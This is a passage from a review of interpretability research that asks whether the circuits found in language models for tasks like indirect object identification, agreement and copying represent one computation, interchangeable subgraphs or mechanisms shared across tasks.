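Rai and colleagues say that transfer weakens with distance. Edge overlap does fall gradually, from between 0.60 and 0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and last. But the faithfulness of the first position's circuit declines only a little up to the seventh position, then collapses at the eighth. This looks more like a break between the last item and the others than like eight mechanisms or a gradual change from one to another. The model may have an extra way of finding the last item because it is nearest the question. That would also fit the scores of the eighth position's circuit, since a circuit with both the general mechanism and the extra route would work at every position. This is a guess, and testing it would require looking at what the components do.

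### Grouping prompts by their scores

If averaging is the problem, prompts can be grouped before averaging. Rai and colleagues score the edges for each prompt separately and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99% of the total score. They then use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets, and search for one circuit per group. When they applied this method to mixtures of different tasks, no group contained prompts from more than one task.

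The algorithm worked less well within tasks. It largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transfers, and in four of these the groups' circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random groups. The researchers had to tell the algorithm how many groups to form, because their automatic rule typically split two or three variants into about ten groups. They present the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

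### Name order and wording in IOI

Franco and colleagues avoid averaging over prompts by tracing a circuit for each one. Their method starts from the attention heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, it finds the contributions from earlier components that make the head attend where it does, counting only those whose removal would push the attention below a threshold. It then repeats the search for the heads that made those contributions. They call each contribution a signal, which is what a component writes along a particular direction that the later head reads. The method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt for contrast, so the choice of contrast can't influence the result.

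They applied it to IOI prompts in both name orders and 15 wordings, leaving out prompts that the model got wrong. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters, which followed the wording. In mGPT, a multilingual model, they grouped first by name order and then by language. So the circuits for the same task group differently in different models, and a researcher couldn't have predicted from the definition of the task which differences between prompts would matter.

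The two clusters in GPT-2 small share many components and signals. They differ mainly at one of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, which receives very different signals in the two name orders. In the answer-second sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the match draws the name mover's attention to "Kelly". In an answer-first sentence, the right name is the first item, and the name mover relies on vaguer cues about repeated or parallel structure.

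According to the one-computation view, GPT-2 small rejects the repeated name in both orders. If Franco and colleagues are right, the model uses partly different information in each order, so these would be two computations by the definition used here. They would also be a few procedures that each cover an unlimited number of sentences, which the argument from a model's finite size allows.

The change at the name mover doesn't show on its own that there are two computations. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers the position where the repeated name first appeared, which is the second position in answer-first sentences and the first in answer-second ones. A single computation with a variable for position would therefore also send different signals to the same head, perhaps even opposite ones. The better evidence for two computations is that the model produces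 the signals differently, marking the second item in only one of the two orders.

The quality of that evidence depends partly on the descriptions of the signals. Franco and colleagues had a language model write these descriptions from text in which each signal was strong, and they call them suggestive. About 63% of the signals they sampled in GPT-2 small had a description that passed their statistical test. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, so part of each circuit's origin is missing.

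Franco and colleagues compare the clusters by their edges and signals, but don't run one cluster's circuit on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues ran that test on the two name orders, using their own circuits. In GPT-2 small, the answer-second circuit recovered 0.55 of the model's behaviour on answer-first sentences, close to the 0.59 recovered by the answer-first circuit. On answer-second sentences, the answer-first circuit recovered only 0.52, against 0.85 for the answer-second circuit. Direct edge ablation gave the same asymmetry, with scores of 0.54 and 0.94 on answer-second sentences. So name order makes a functional difference in this model, and answer-second sentences require something that the answer-first circuit lacks. An obvious candidate is the marking of the second item, but this is again one-way transfer, which is ambiguous. In Qwen, the circuits for the two orders were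 nearly interchangeable.

### Unlimited templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* draws the most pessimistic conclusion from results of this kind. The researchers used 15 sentence patterns for subject-verb agreement, each in a singular and a plural version, and found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. They scored the edges with a refinement of EAP-IG that accounts for how much an edge's activity changes at each step between the two prompts. The circuits fell into two groups. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with those in the other group.

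Random variation in the search is unlikely to explain this, since it would also have reduced the overlap within the groups. One possible reason for a split is that finding the subject takes more work in some sentences than in others, even though the verb agrees with the subject in all of them. After "The teacher from the offices" the verb has to agree with the first noun, and after "The teachers that the parent" with the second. A model could get the second kind right by using whichever noun came last, but this shortcut would fail on the first kind.

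The researchers doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because different templates activate different circuits and the number of possible templates is unlimited. They argue that, for the same reason, nobody can reliably predict how changing a known circuit will affect the model's behavior on an unseen template.

The claim that the circuits differ rests almost entirely on structural overlap, which can be low even when two circuits are interchangeable. In Llama, for example, the circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers overlapped at 0.36, one of the lowest figures that Rai and colleagues report. Yet each was as faithful on the other's prompts as the circuit found for those prompts, at 0.93 for two numbers and 0.90 for three. An overlap near zero is more striking, but it is also evidence only about structure.

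*Demystifying Variance* includes one functional check, on a single pair of prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". Their circuits contained 712 and 754 edges and had an overlap of 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 in probability, but the first prompt's circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.22. This failure is worrying for anyone who wants to steer a model through its circuits. In the other direction, the second prompt's circuit favoured the right form on the first prompt by 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model, despite the small overlap. This is another case of one-way transfer, but a single pair is too little evidence to judge how common either outcome is.

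The inference from unlimited templates to an unattainable circuit is weaker still, because it requires the number of circuits to keep growing as templates are added. The main result is evidence against such growth, since 30 versions of the sentences produced two groups. If every further template fell into one of those two, a pair of circuits would cover the whole task. Similarly, Franco and colleagues found two clusters for 15 wordings in GPT-2 small, and seven of the eight list positions in Qwen look fairly similar.

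Pythia-160M better supports the pessimistic view, because its IOI circuits do divide by wording, and new wordings might keep producing new clusters. Researchers could test this by adding templates and counting how often every circuit found so far fails on a new one. If the count levels off, the task has a manageable number of mechanisms. If it keeps rising, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* is right about that task in that model. The test would have to measure whether circuits transfer to new templates, not how much they overlap, or it would count redundant routes as new mechanisms.

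The researchers also examined whether training a model with most of its connections forced to zero could merge the circuits. This method is known to make circuits smaller. They used small models for computer code, and one task was choosing the right closing quotation mark. Circuits from different templates for this task overlapped at 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality, so sparse training had not merged them. Both figures are far above the near-zero overlap between the two groups in subject-verb agreement, which suggests that circuits do not split this sharply on every task.

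The practical warning still applies despite these objections. A few groups may cover every template, but a researcher who has sampled only one group won't know that the others exist, and a good faithfulness score on held-out prompts from the same templates won't reveal them. *Demystifying Variance* suggests using the similarity of circuits across templates as a rough guide to how far to trust an intervention. For a task like refusal, where users can phrase a request however they like, that means testing the intervention on phrasings that weren't used to find the circuit.

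## The view that different circuits can carry out one computation

Low overlap between two circuits may result from the search that found them. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that a search picks one of many interchangeable subgraphs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* goes further, claiming that a model contains many distinct mechanisms for a single task, all active in normal use.

### Redundant routes

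Suppose a model favours the right answer by 3 logits and has two routes to it, p and q, either of which supplies the full 3 logits when the other is missing. If ACDC tries deleting p first, the output hardly changes because q still supplies the 3 logits, so ACDC removes p. Deleting q would then eliminate the 3-logit advantage, so ACDC keeps q. If ACDC had tried q first, it would have kept p. The two circuits share nothing in this part of the network, although the model and the prompts are the same.

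Real models contain backup components. In GPT-2 small, backup name mover heads take over when a researcher ablates the regular ones, and later work calls this kind of compensation the hydra effect. Because of it, ablating one component at a time can lead researchers to underestimate how much a component normally contributes.

A small change in the search procedure can change which circuit it finds. The heads within a layer work in parallel, so their numbering is arbitrary, but ACDC visits them in numerical order. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* changed only this order and got different circuits for IOI. The circuits had 353 edges on average, and only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

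### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task called literal sequence copying. Each prompt has the form A B C D E T, then ten unrelated words, then A B C D E again, and the correct next word is T. The words are random, so their meaning does not help predict T.

The researchers grouped lowercase words into four bands by how often they appear in the Pythia models' training text. Each band contained 703 words, with the same mix of lengths. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to natural frequency. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, three times per condition with newly drawn words, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

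In the table, overlap is the Jaccard overlap of edges, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top prediction is the right word.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
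| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The smallest model performs the task poorly even when intact, so the main conclusions concern the other four. In all five, two circuits for the same band overlap only slightly more than two circuits for different bands. The difference is statistically reliable, but most of the variation is unrelated to word frequency, since it also appears when ACDC runs repeatedly on one band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appear in all three runs on a band. Even so, circuits from one run are about as accurate on another run's prompts as on their own, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

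Across conditions, the average loss is only two or three percentage points, but the loss differs by direction. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. This would probably count as one-way transfer under Rai and colleagues' criterion. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size. ACDC keeps more edges for rare words (3.2% of the model's edges, against 2.5% for the most common), so those circuits include most of what the smaller ones contain.

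That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why rare words need more edges. The intact models also process rare words somewhat differently. Even if this is one computation, the prediction settles later for rare words, after 78% to 90% of the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The researchers did not find the cause.

### The shared core

The researchers then sorted the edges by the number of conditions in which they appeared. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because an edge is excluded from the common set if even one search finds an alternative, but is still included when the threshold is three of the five conditions, as long as it appears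 in that many.

The edges found in all conditions include most of the known mechanism for copying, in which induction heads use the output of previous token heads. All 25 heads in the largest model that show the induction attention pattern belong to this core. Edges found in only one condition achieved nothing by themselves, and only 1% to 2% of them recurred in all three runs. In an EAP-IG ranking of all edges, these edges mostly fell near or below the cut-off, where small differences in score determine which edges a search keeps.

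To test whether a band's own edges help that band in particular, the researchers started from the edges common to all conditions, added those specific to one band, and calculated

transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other conditions) / (gain on the band's own prompts)

In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, an efficiency of 0.97. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, 0.81. However, the test seems less specific than its description. In all five models, the gain on a band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. This suggests that the researchers added back everything outside the core, including edges that several bands share. If so, the result still shows that whole circuits transfer well on average, but it is not separate evidence about band-specific edges.

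In every model, circuits were slightly more accurate on their own band, by 0.016 to 0.029, and the difference was statistically significant. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this a side effect of ablating with activity from other prompts, because it disappears when they set the activity to zero. But zero ablation also leaves circuits in the larger models with almost no accuracy to compare. When they used average activity, the advantage rose to about 0.07 in two models, though it was not significant. Frequency could therefore still have a weak effect on the computation.

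They also ran interchange interventions, which don't depend on the circuits. They took the residual stream at the final position of a prompt from one band and inserted it into the run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made almost no difference. The swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the model may already have found the word to copy. In that case, the swap shows that the model represents its answer the same way for every band, but reveals little about how it found the answer.

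### Testing edges or whole components

A circuit's score also depends on which edges keep their normal activity during the test. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges do. In source-level evaluation, every edge leaving a component does if the circuit includes any of them. An early attention head can have hundreds of outgoing edges, so selecting one may restore hundreds that the search rejected.

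Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions. Accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation, by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, where edge-level accuracy was only about 0.12. Source-level evaluation can therefore make a very incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

The lenient test also makes circuits look more alike, because two circuits that select different edges from the same components get the same score. Such circuits would trivially pass a transfer test despite their differences. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, earlier comparisons across models and languages worked at the level of components or source nodes. The similarities found in those studies support the view that a label refers to one computation, but they are coarser than a match between edges would be.

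### Agreement and a task with two rules

The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model had to choose between "is" and "are" when a nearer noun had the opposite number from the subject. With three bands of nouns matched for length, transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99. A circuit's advantage on its own band was at most 0.019 and was significant in only one model. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

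Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger here, and in four of the five models transfer was slightly better from common nouns to rare ones. This supports the explanation that circuit size caused the one-way transfer in copying. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found two groups of agreement circuits by varying the sentence structure, but all the prompts here had the same structure, so the results don't conflict.

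A null result is weak evidence if the method could not have found a difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task that requires two rules. After one cue token, the model must copy the word that followed the query earlier in the prompt, and after the other, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged only copying, and ablating MLP blocks damaged only recall from the table.

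The same procedure gave a very different result on these six models. Circuits from repeated searches on one rule had an overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two computations when one depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. The researchers acknowledge that it might still miss competing mechanisms inside an ordinary pretrained model, which may be much less clearly separated.

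They list other limits too. The experiments cover two tasks, one model family and one kind of variation, and most of the circuits come from ACDC. The copying tests could reliably detect only accuracy advantages above 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The circuits don't distinguish between positions in the text or between features inside a single component. If two bands used the same edge at different positions or with different features, the edge would count as shared, and transfer would look better than it is.

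### Twenty subgraphs for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* deliberately searches for different circuits. It uses DiscoGP, a method that gives every edge an adjustable weight and trains the weights until a small set of edges can do the task while all the others carry zero. The paper calls this subgraph a sheaf. After finding one sheaf, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that sheaf's edges.

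In GPT-2 small this gave two sheaves for IOI, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other tasks or groups of tasks, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5% to 11%.

These figures depend on the penalty and on counting edges rather than components. Without the penalty, two IOI searches from different random starting points overlapped at 18.5%. The two sheaves share 64% of their components, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same size, and differ mostly in how those components are connected.

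The researchers then ran the penalised search 20 times. The sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* presents this as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core. But the 11 shared edges look a lot like a very small core, because 20 random sets as large as the sheaves would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time.

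The researchers extracted a subgraph of three edges from these 11, and it was right on 86.7% of the prompts. The first edge runs from the input to the MLP block in layer 0, the second from that block to head 7 in layer 10, and the third from that head to the output. The second edge supplies only the head's value, which is the content the head passes on. No edge supplies its query or key, which determine where a head attends.

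### Sufficient in isolation

A subgraph selected by optimisation to do a task alone may use a method that the intact model doesn't. The three-edge subgraph is probably an example. Its attention head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues classed as negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. The head's query and key receive no input, so it can't distinguish between positions and should attend to all of them equally. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once.

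This would solve most IOI sentences by counting names. In the intact model, the same head attends mostly to "Mary" and works against the right answer. This account is an inference from the wiring, but researchers could test it. If it is right, the three edges should fail on sentences in which both names occur equally often.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives several reasons to think its sheaves also matter in the intact model. Removing either IOI sheaf lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing between two names, so the model depends on something in each sheaf. But the search objective includes a completeness term, which favours sheaves whose removal disables the rest of the model, so the search may have included some edges because removing them does damage.

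The result also counts against the idea that the two sheaves are independent mechanisms. Removing the first sheaf leaves most of the model in place, including 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges. If the second sheaf were a separate working mechanism, the model should still perform the task, but it doesn't. Either the 96 edges the sheaves share are crucial, or the second sheaf works only when the rest of the model is turned off.

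Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This shows that the edges matter in the intact model, though the result is hard to interpret because the three edges form a chain. Removing one should already stop whatever passes along the chain, so the further damage from removing a second must involve other routes.

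The researchers also argue that their sheaves differ from backup heads because the sheaves are already active in normal operation. Running a sheaf in isolation can't establish this, because doing so switches off about 96% of the model's edges, and backup heads would take over under those conditions.

Finally, they tried to show that IOI doesn't require the three edges. They found no accurate sheaf without them on ordinary IOI prompts, but found some when they searched on each name order separately. They conclude that the three edges look indispensable only when IOI counts as a single task. But if the right name always comes first, a subgraph can score perfectly by picking the first name. That would be a different computation, so this result doesn't show that one computation has several mechanisms.

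*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a mathematical argument that circuits shouldn't be unique. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the output on each prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. GPT-2 small has an enormous number of possible 1,000-edge subgraphs. If these outnumber the distinguishable outputs, at least two must produce nearly the same output. If they outnumber them by enough, two subgraphs with nearly the same output will also have few edges in common.

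The assumption that contributions simply add up is a strong one for a network with many layers. The number of distinguishable outputs also grows exponentially with the number of test prompts, so a larger dataset weakens the guarantee that two subgraphs will match. The counting argument also shows only that the subgraphs match each other, but a faithful circuit has to match the full model.

The experiments show that a faithful, sparse subgraph for IOI is far from unique, so researchers shouldn't call the first one they find "the" circuit. But they don't establish that GPT-2 small runs many separate mechanisms for the task side by side. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard unstable searches and interchangeable subgraphs as demonstrated, but independent pathways inside the model only as consistent with their results. They say that targeted ablation of several circuits would be needed to determine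 whether such pathways exist.

### Several perfect explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a perfect search would find a unique answer, using networks small enough for them to check every candidate. They trained feed-forward networks on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false output. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

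They tried two ways of explaining the network. In the first, they looked for subnetworks that reproduce its output without error, then asked which logical operations the neurons in each could be performing. They found several such subnetworks, and a single subnetwork could be interpreted in several consistent ways. In the second, they started from a candidate algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. Two different algorithms for XOR got perfect scores, and each could be found in more than one place in the network.

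These explanations conflict. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is true, but not both" or as "the first is true and the second isn't, or the reverse". These have different intermediate steps, so they are different computations by the definition used here. The finding that many subnetworks work supports the idea that circuits are interchangeable, but the finding that several algorithms fit poses a problem for it, because even a perfect score on interchange interventions may not establish which computation a network performs.

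It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. Tasks like IOI allow far more varied tests, but language models also have far more components in which a researcher could locate a candidate algorithm.

### Low overlap and failed transfer

In the largest Pythia model, two searches on the same kind of prompt had an overlap of only 0.385, so a similar overlap between two variants of a task is little evidence of two computations. The near-zero overlap between the two groups of agreement circuits in *Demystifying Variance* is stronger evidence. The frequency experiments produced no split that sharp, and the overlap between the IOI sheaves fell to 4.1% only under a deliberate penalty.

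Redundancy doesn't explain why circuits for IOI sentences with names fail to transfer to sentences with letters, and the reverse, because interchangeable circuits should work on each other's prompts. Smaller failures remain ambiguous, including the 20-point difference between directions in the largest Pythia model. In the copying experiments, circuits lost at most about 1% of their accuracy when moved between repeated searches on the same kind of prompt. Compared with that baseline, a much larger loss on a new variant needs some other explanation, such as a difference in circuit size or a second computation.

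## The view that computation is not divided by task

Human-defined tasks might be the wrong units to look for in a model, whether each task has one mechanism, several or many interchangeable ones. Training teaches a model to predict the next word in all kinds of text, without marking where one task ends and another begins. The model's working parts could be general operations that many tasks use, such as looking at the previous word. They could also be much smaller than a task, such as recognising one particular name. In either case, the model might have no separate "IOI circuit".

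### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani turned this idea into two measurements. They extracted 1,000 single-prompt circuits per task, each made up of the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. If S is the task's circuit (the components found in at least half of these) and Cᵢ is the circuit of prompt i, the consistency of S is

reuse = average over prompts of (number of components in both S and Cᵢ) / (number in Cᵢ)

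A reuse of 1 means that the task's circuit covers everything important on every prompt. Specificity is a comparison between ablations. Let Δ(A, B) be the number of percentage points that accuracy on task A loses when the researcher ablates the circuit of task B. Then

specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B

If ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 70 points, and ablating the other circuits lowered it by 40 points on average, the gap would be 30 points. A gap near zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than other tasks' circuits do. A third figure, necessity, is the extra accuracy lost when the circuit is ablated instead of a random set of other components, as a share of the intact model's accuracy.

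The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions. The five models had two to four billion parameters. Li and Subramani scored components with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the slopes in EAP-IG with a signal designed to conserve attribution across layers. The table gives the median reuse and the mean of the other two measures.

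| Nodes | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons in MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons in MLP blocks | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The same heads and blocks recur across prompts for a single task, but they also recur across different tasks. Ablating a task's own neurons damages performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, but hardly any individual neurons recur across prompts for the same task. Neither level gives a set of components that is both stable within a task and specific to it, which is what the phrase "the circuit for addition" seems to imply.

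Which components end up in a circuit also depends more on the method than on the task. The two methods' component circuits for the same task overlap at 0.23, less than either method's circuits for two different tasks (about 0.38 for RelP). This isn't true of neurons, where the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap at 0.16 and circuits for different tasks overlap at 0.12 or less.

High consistency also does not by itself show that a model has a mechanism for a task, because the same components can recur across the task's prompts even when the model can't do it. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through its training and found that consistency was highest in the first 32 billion of about 4,000 billion tokens, when the model was still close to chance on most of the tasks.

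### Large shared parts

Circuits lack specificity at the level of heads and blocks because an MLP block is a very large node and nearly every task needs most of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, circuits contained an average of all 28 of the model's MLP blocks for addition and between 17 and 22 for the other tasks. In the two Gemma models, which have 26 MLP blocks each, a typical circuit had 24 components, at least 20 of them MLP blocks. Setting that many blocks to zero would probably break any task, whichever circuit they came from. Using average activity instead of zero gave almost the same specificity gap, 1.6 points, but it removes the same blocks.

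The Gemma circuits also leave too few MLP blocks to build a random control with the same mix of heads and blocks, so the necessity figures for those models are hard to interpret. Removing RelP's component circuits reduced accuracy by only 11% more than removing random components did, so those circuits had little special importance for any task.

Li and Subramani addressed part of this by splitting each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one task. They used only components that appear in every single-prompt circuit. If the shared blocks had masked a task-specific remainder, ablating the exclusive components should have hurt their own task most. In most cases, ablating them hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other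 tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appear in the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One of the heads puts most of its attention on the start-of-text marker, as heads commonly do when there is no relevant information to retrieve. Another, head 18 in layer 15, attends more to the body of the prompt than 99.9% of the model's heads do. From the last position, it puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition prompts, 47% on the "true" and "false" terms in logic prompts and 47% on the names in IOI prompts. It seems to perform a general operation, retrieving whatever the question is about, but a researcher who had studied only IOI might well have called it a name mover.

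The results for neurons also need caution, because Li and Subramani's neurons are all in MLP blocks. This analysis leaves out the attention heads that perform most of the known computation for IOI, so it is unsurprising that ablating the IOI neurons left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

In Gemma-2-2B, researchers also tested a different small unit, the sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature has a clearer meaning than a neuron. The features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, with a mean reuse of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons.

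In the IOI task, ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features which select the answer differ from prompt to prompt. For example, a feature for "Mary" would be inactive when the answer is "Anne". Low consistency among small units may therefore partly reflect the changing content of the prompts, and the model could still be processing that content in the same way each time.

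### One class of heads, several tasks

MLP blocks are so large that finding the same ones used in different tasks is only weak evidence that computation is not divided by task. Stronger evidence would be a small group of attention heads, with a known function, that drives several unrelated tasks. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports something close to this for previous token heads, which attend to the word just before the current one.

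Xu selected groups of heads by where they attend, ablated each group, and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only 8 of the 64 feed-forward networks in a layer. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, continuing an ordered series such as the days of the week, and variable binding, in which the model reads where two people live and then completes a sentence about one of them. The table shows the change in OLMoE's accuracy, in percentage points.

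| Task | Previous token heads ablated | Heads selected for the task ablated |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | +26 | −18 |
| Greater-than | −6.0 | −4.6 |
| Ordered series | −57.6 | −1.7 |
| Variable binding | −37.6 | −9.2 |

On three of the four tasks, the general-purpose heads mattered more than the heads Xu had picked for that task. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models perform tasks by building on a shared mechanism for tracking position. IOI would be an exception because it depends so directly on copying a name at the end of the sentence.

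The data support reuse better than they support this explanation. On greater-than, the difference is small, and the comparison is between eight previous token heads and five task heads. When Xu measured the model's margin in favour of correct years, the task heads mattered slightly more. Neither of the other two models, both ordinary transformers, shows the same pattern across tasks, but previous token heads matter in them too. Ablating them lowered Pythia's score by 82 points on IOI and 28 on ordered series, and OLMo's by 32 points on variable binding. Xu calls the evidence a starting hypothesis, since it comes from a single mixture-of-experts model.

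Another reason for caution is that Xu reports that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in only 57% of IOI sentences, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar ones. Xu's paper doesn't explain the difference.

Xu's results for variable binding in Pythia show that describing a head by a task can be very misleading. Ablating the five heads that attended most to the right city, and so seemed likely to perform the binding, raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five were mainly heads that attend to the start of the text, and their output had been interfering with the task.

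### Circuits that do group by kind of task

If computation were shared without regard to task, a circuit found on one task should work fairly well on others. Hanna and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing the circuits of five formal tasks and five functional tasks in five models. Formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, concern grammar and word meaning. Functional tasks, such as IOI and greater-than, require facts, reasoning or keeping track of a situation. In the human brain, one network of regions appears to respond to language but not to arithmetic or reasoning, and the study asked whether language models separate formal and functional tasks in a similar way.

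| Circuits compared | Median edge overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuit overlap doesn't separate formal and functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues clustered tasks by how much their circuits overlapped, greater-than was grouped with the grammar tasks, and naming the category of a thing ("Roses are a type of") was grouped with indirect object identification (IOI). But when they clustered tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. This grouping was even clearer when they rebuilt the circuits from whole components or from single neurons.

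Circuits have low faithfulness on other tasks throughout the table, so this grouping is easy to overinterpret. Even when two tasks are of the same kind, the typical circuit for one recovers little more than a tenth of the model's behaviour on the other. The results therefore support a division by task at least as much as a division into formal and functional language.

They can be reconciled with Li and Subramani's finding that circuits are not specific to their tasks, because the two experiments test different things. Suppose that tasks A and B both need a set of MLP blocks M, that A also needs a head a, and that B also needs a head b. The circuit for A is then M and a, and the circuit for B is M and b. Ablating either circuit removes M and ruins both tasks, so the specificity gap is close to zero. But running the circuit for A by itself fails on B, because b is missing. Circuits can therefore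 share a core and also have task-specific parts, and whether a circuit looks specific depends on whether the researcher removes it or runs it by itself.

Hanna and colleagues found such a shared core. Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and the edges common to all circuits mostly connected one MLP block to another, through the full depth of the model. Excluding this "MLP backbone" shrank the circuits by half or more, but the median overlap between tasks fell only from 0.11 to 0.10, so some tasks share other edges as well. For example, IOI, tracking objects in boxes and recalling the colours of objects on a table have an average overlap of 0.27.

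*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* compared only language and arithmetic, and controlled the wording more carefully. It examined the circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3", for calculating "two times one plus three", and for converting one form into the other. The two calculation circuits were similar even though the prompts shared no symbols, while calculating an expression and spelling it out gave different circuits. The circuits therefore depended more on what the model had to do with its input than on the input's form, which supports human task labels, at least for these prompts.

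They also looked for a computation that language and arithmetic might share. Sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested structure. In "6 + 2 * 5", for example, "2 * 5" forms a unit, as the words of a phrase do. In one task, the model had to identify which part of an expression to calculate first, and in another, the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Neither task's circuit could do the other task. Across the five models, the circuits for calculation and grammar were largely separate, including in tests with larger circuits and with circuits sized to a fixed faithfulness.

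The separation has exceptions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out sums could also calculate them reasonably well when the researchers kept the top 2.5% of edges. They think this circuit contained edges that spelling doesn't need, since smaller circuits in Qwen3-8B transferred much less. The circuit for deciding what to calculate first didn't consistently fall into either group, and neither it nor the calculation circuit could do everything the other does. People normally treat choosing the order of operations as a step in doing the sum, so the human division into subtasks may not fit here even though the broader label does.

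Some task names also describe more than the tests measured, because the researchers scored only the first token of each answer. For "2 * 1 + 3", a model passes the spelling test once it produces "two", so the comparison is between calculating a result and writing out the first number. The models solved between 11% and 37% of the word problems, so the circuits for that task provide little evidence. The tests cover only English prompts and only circuits found with EAP-IG.

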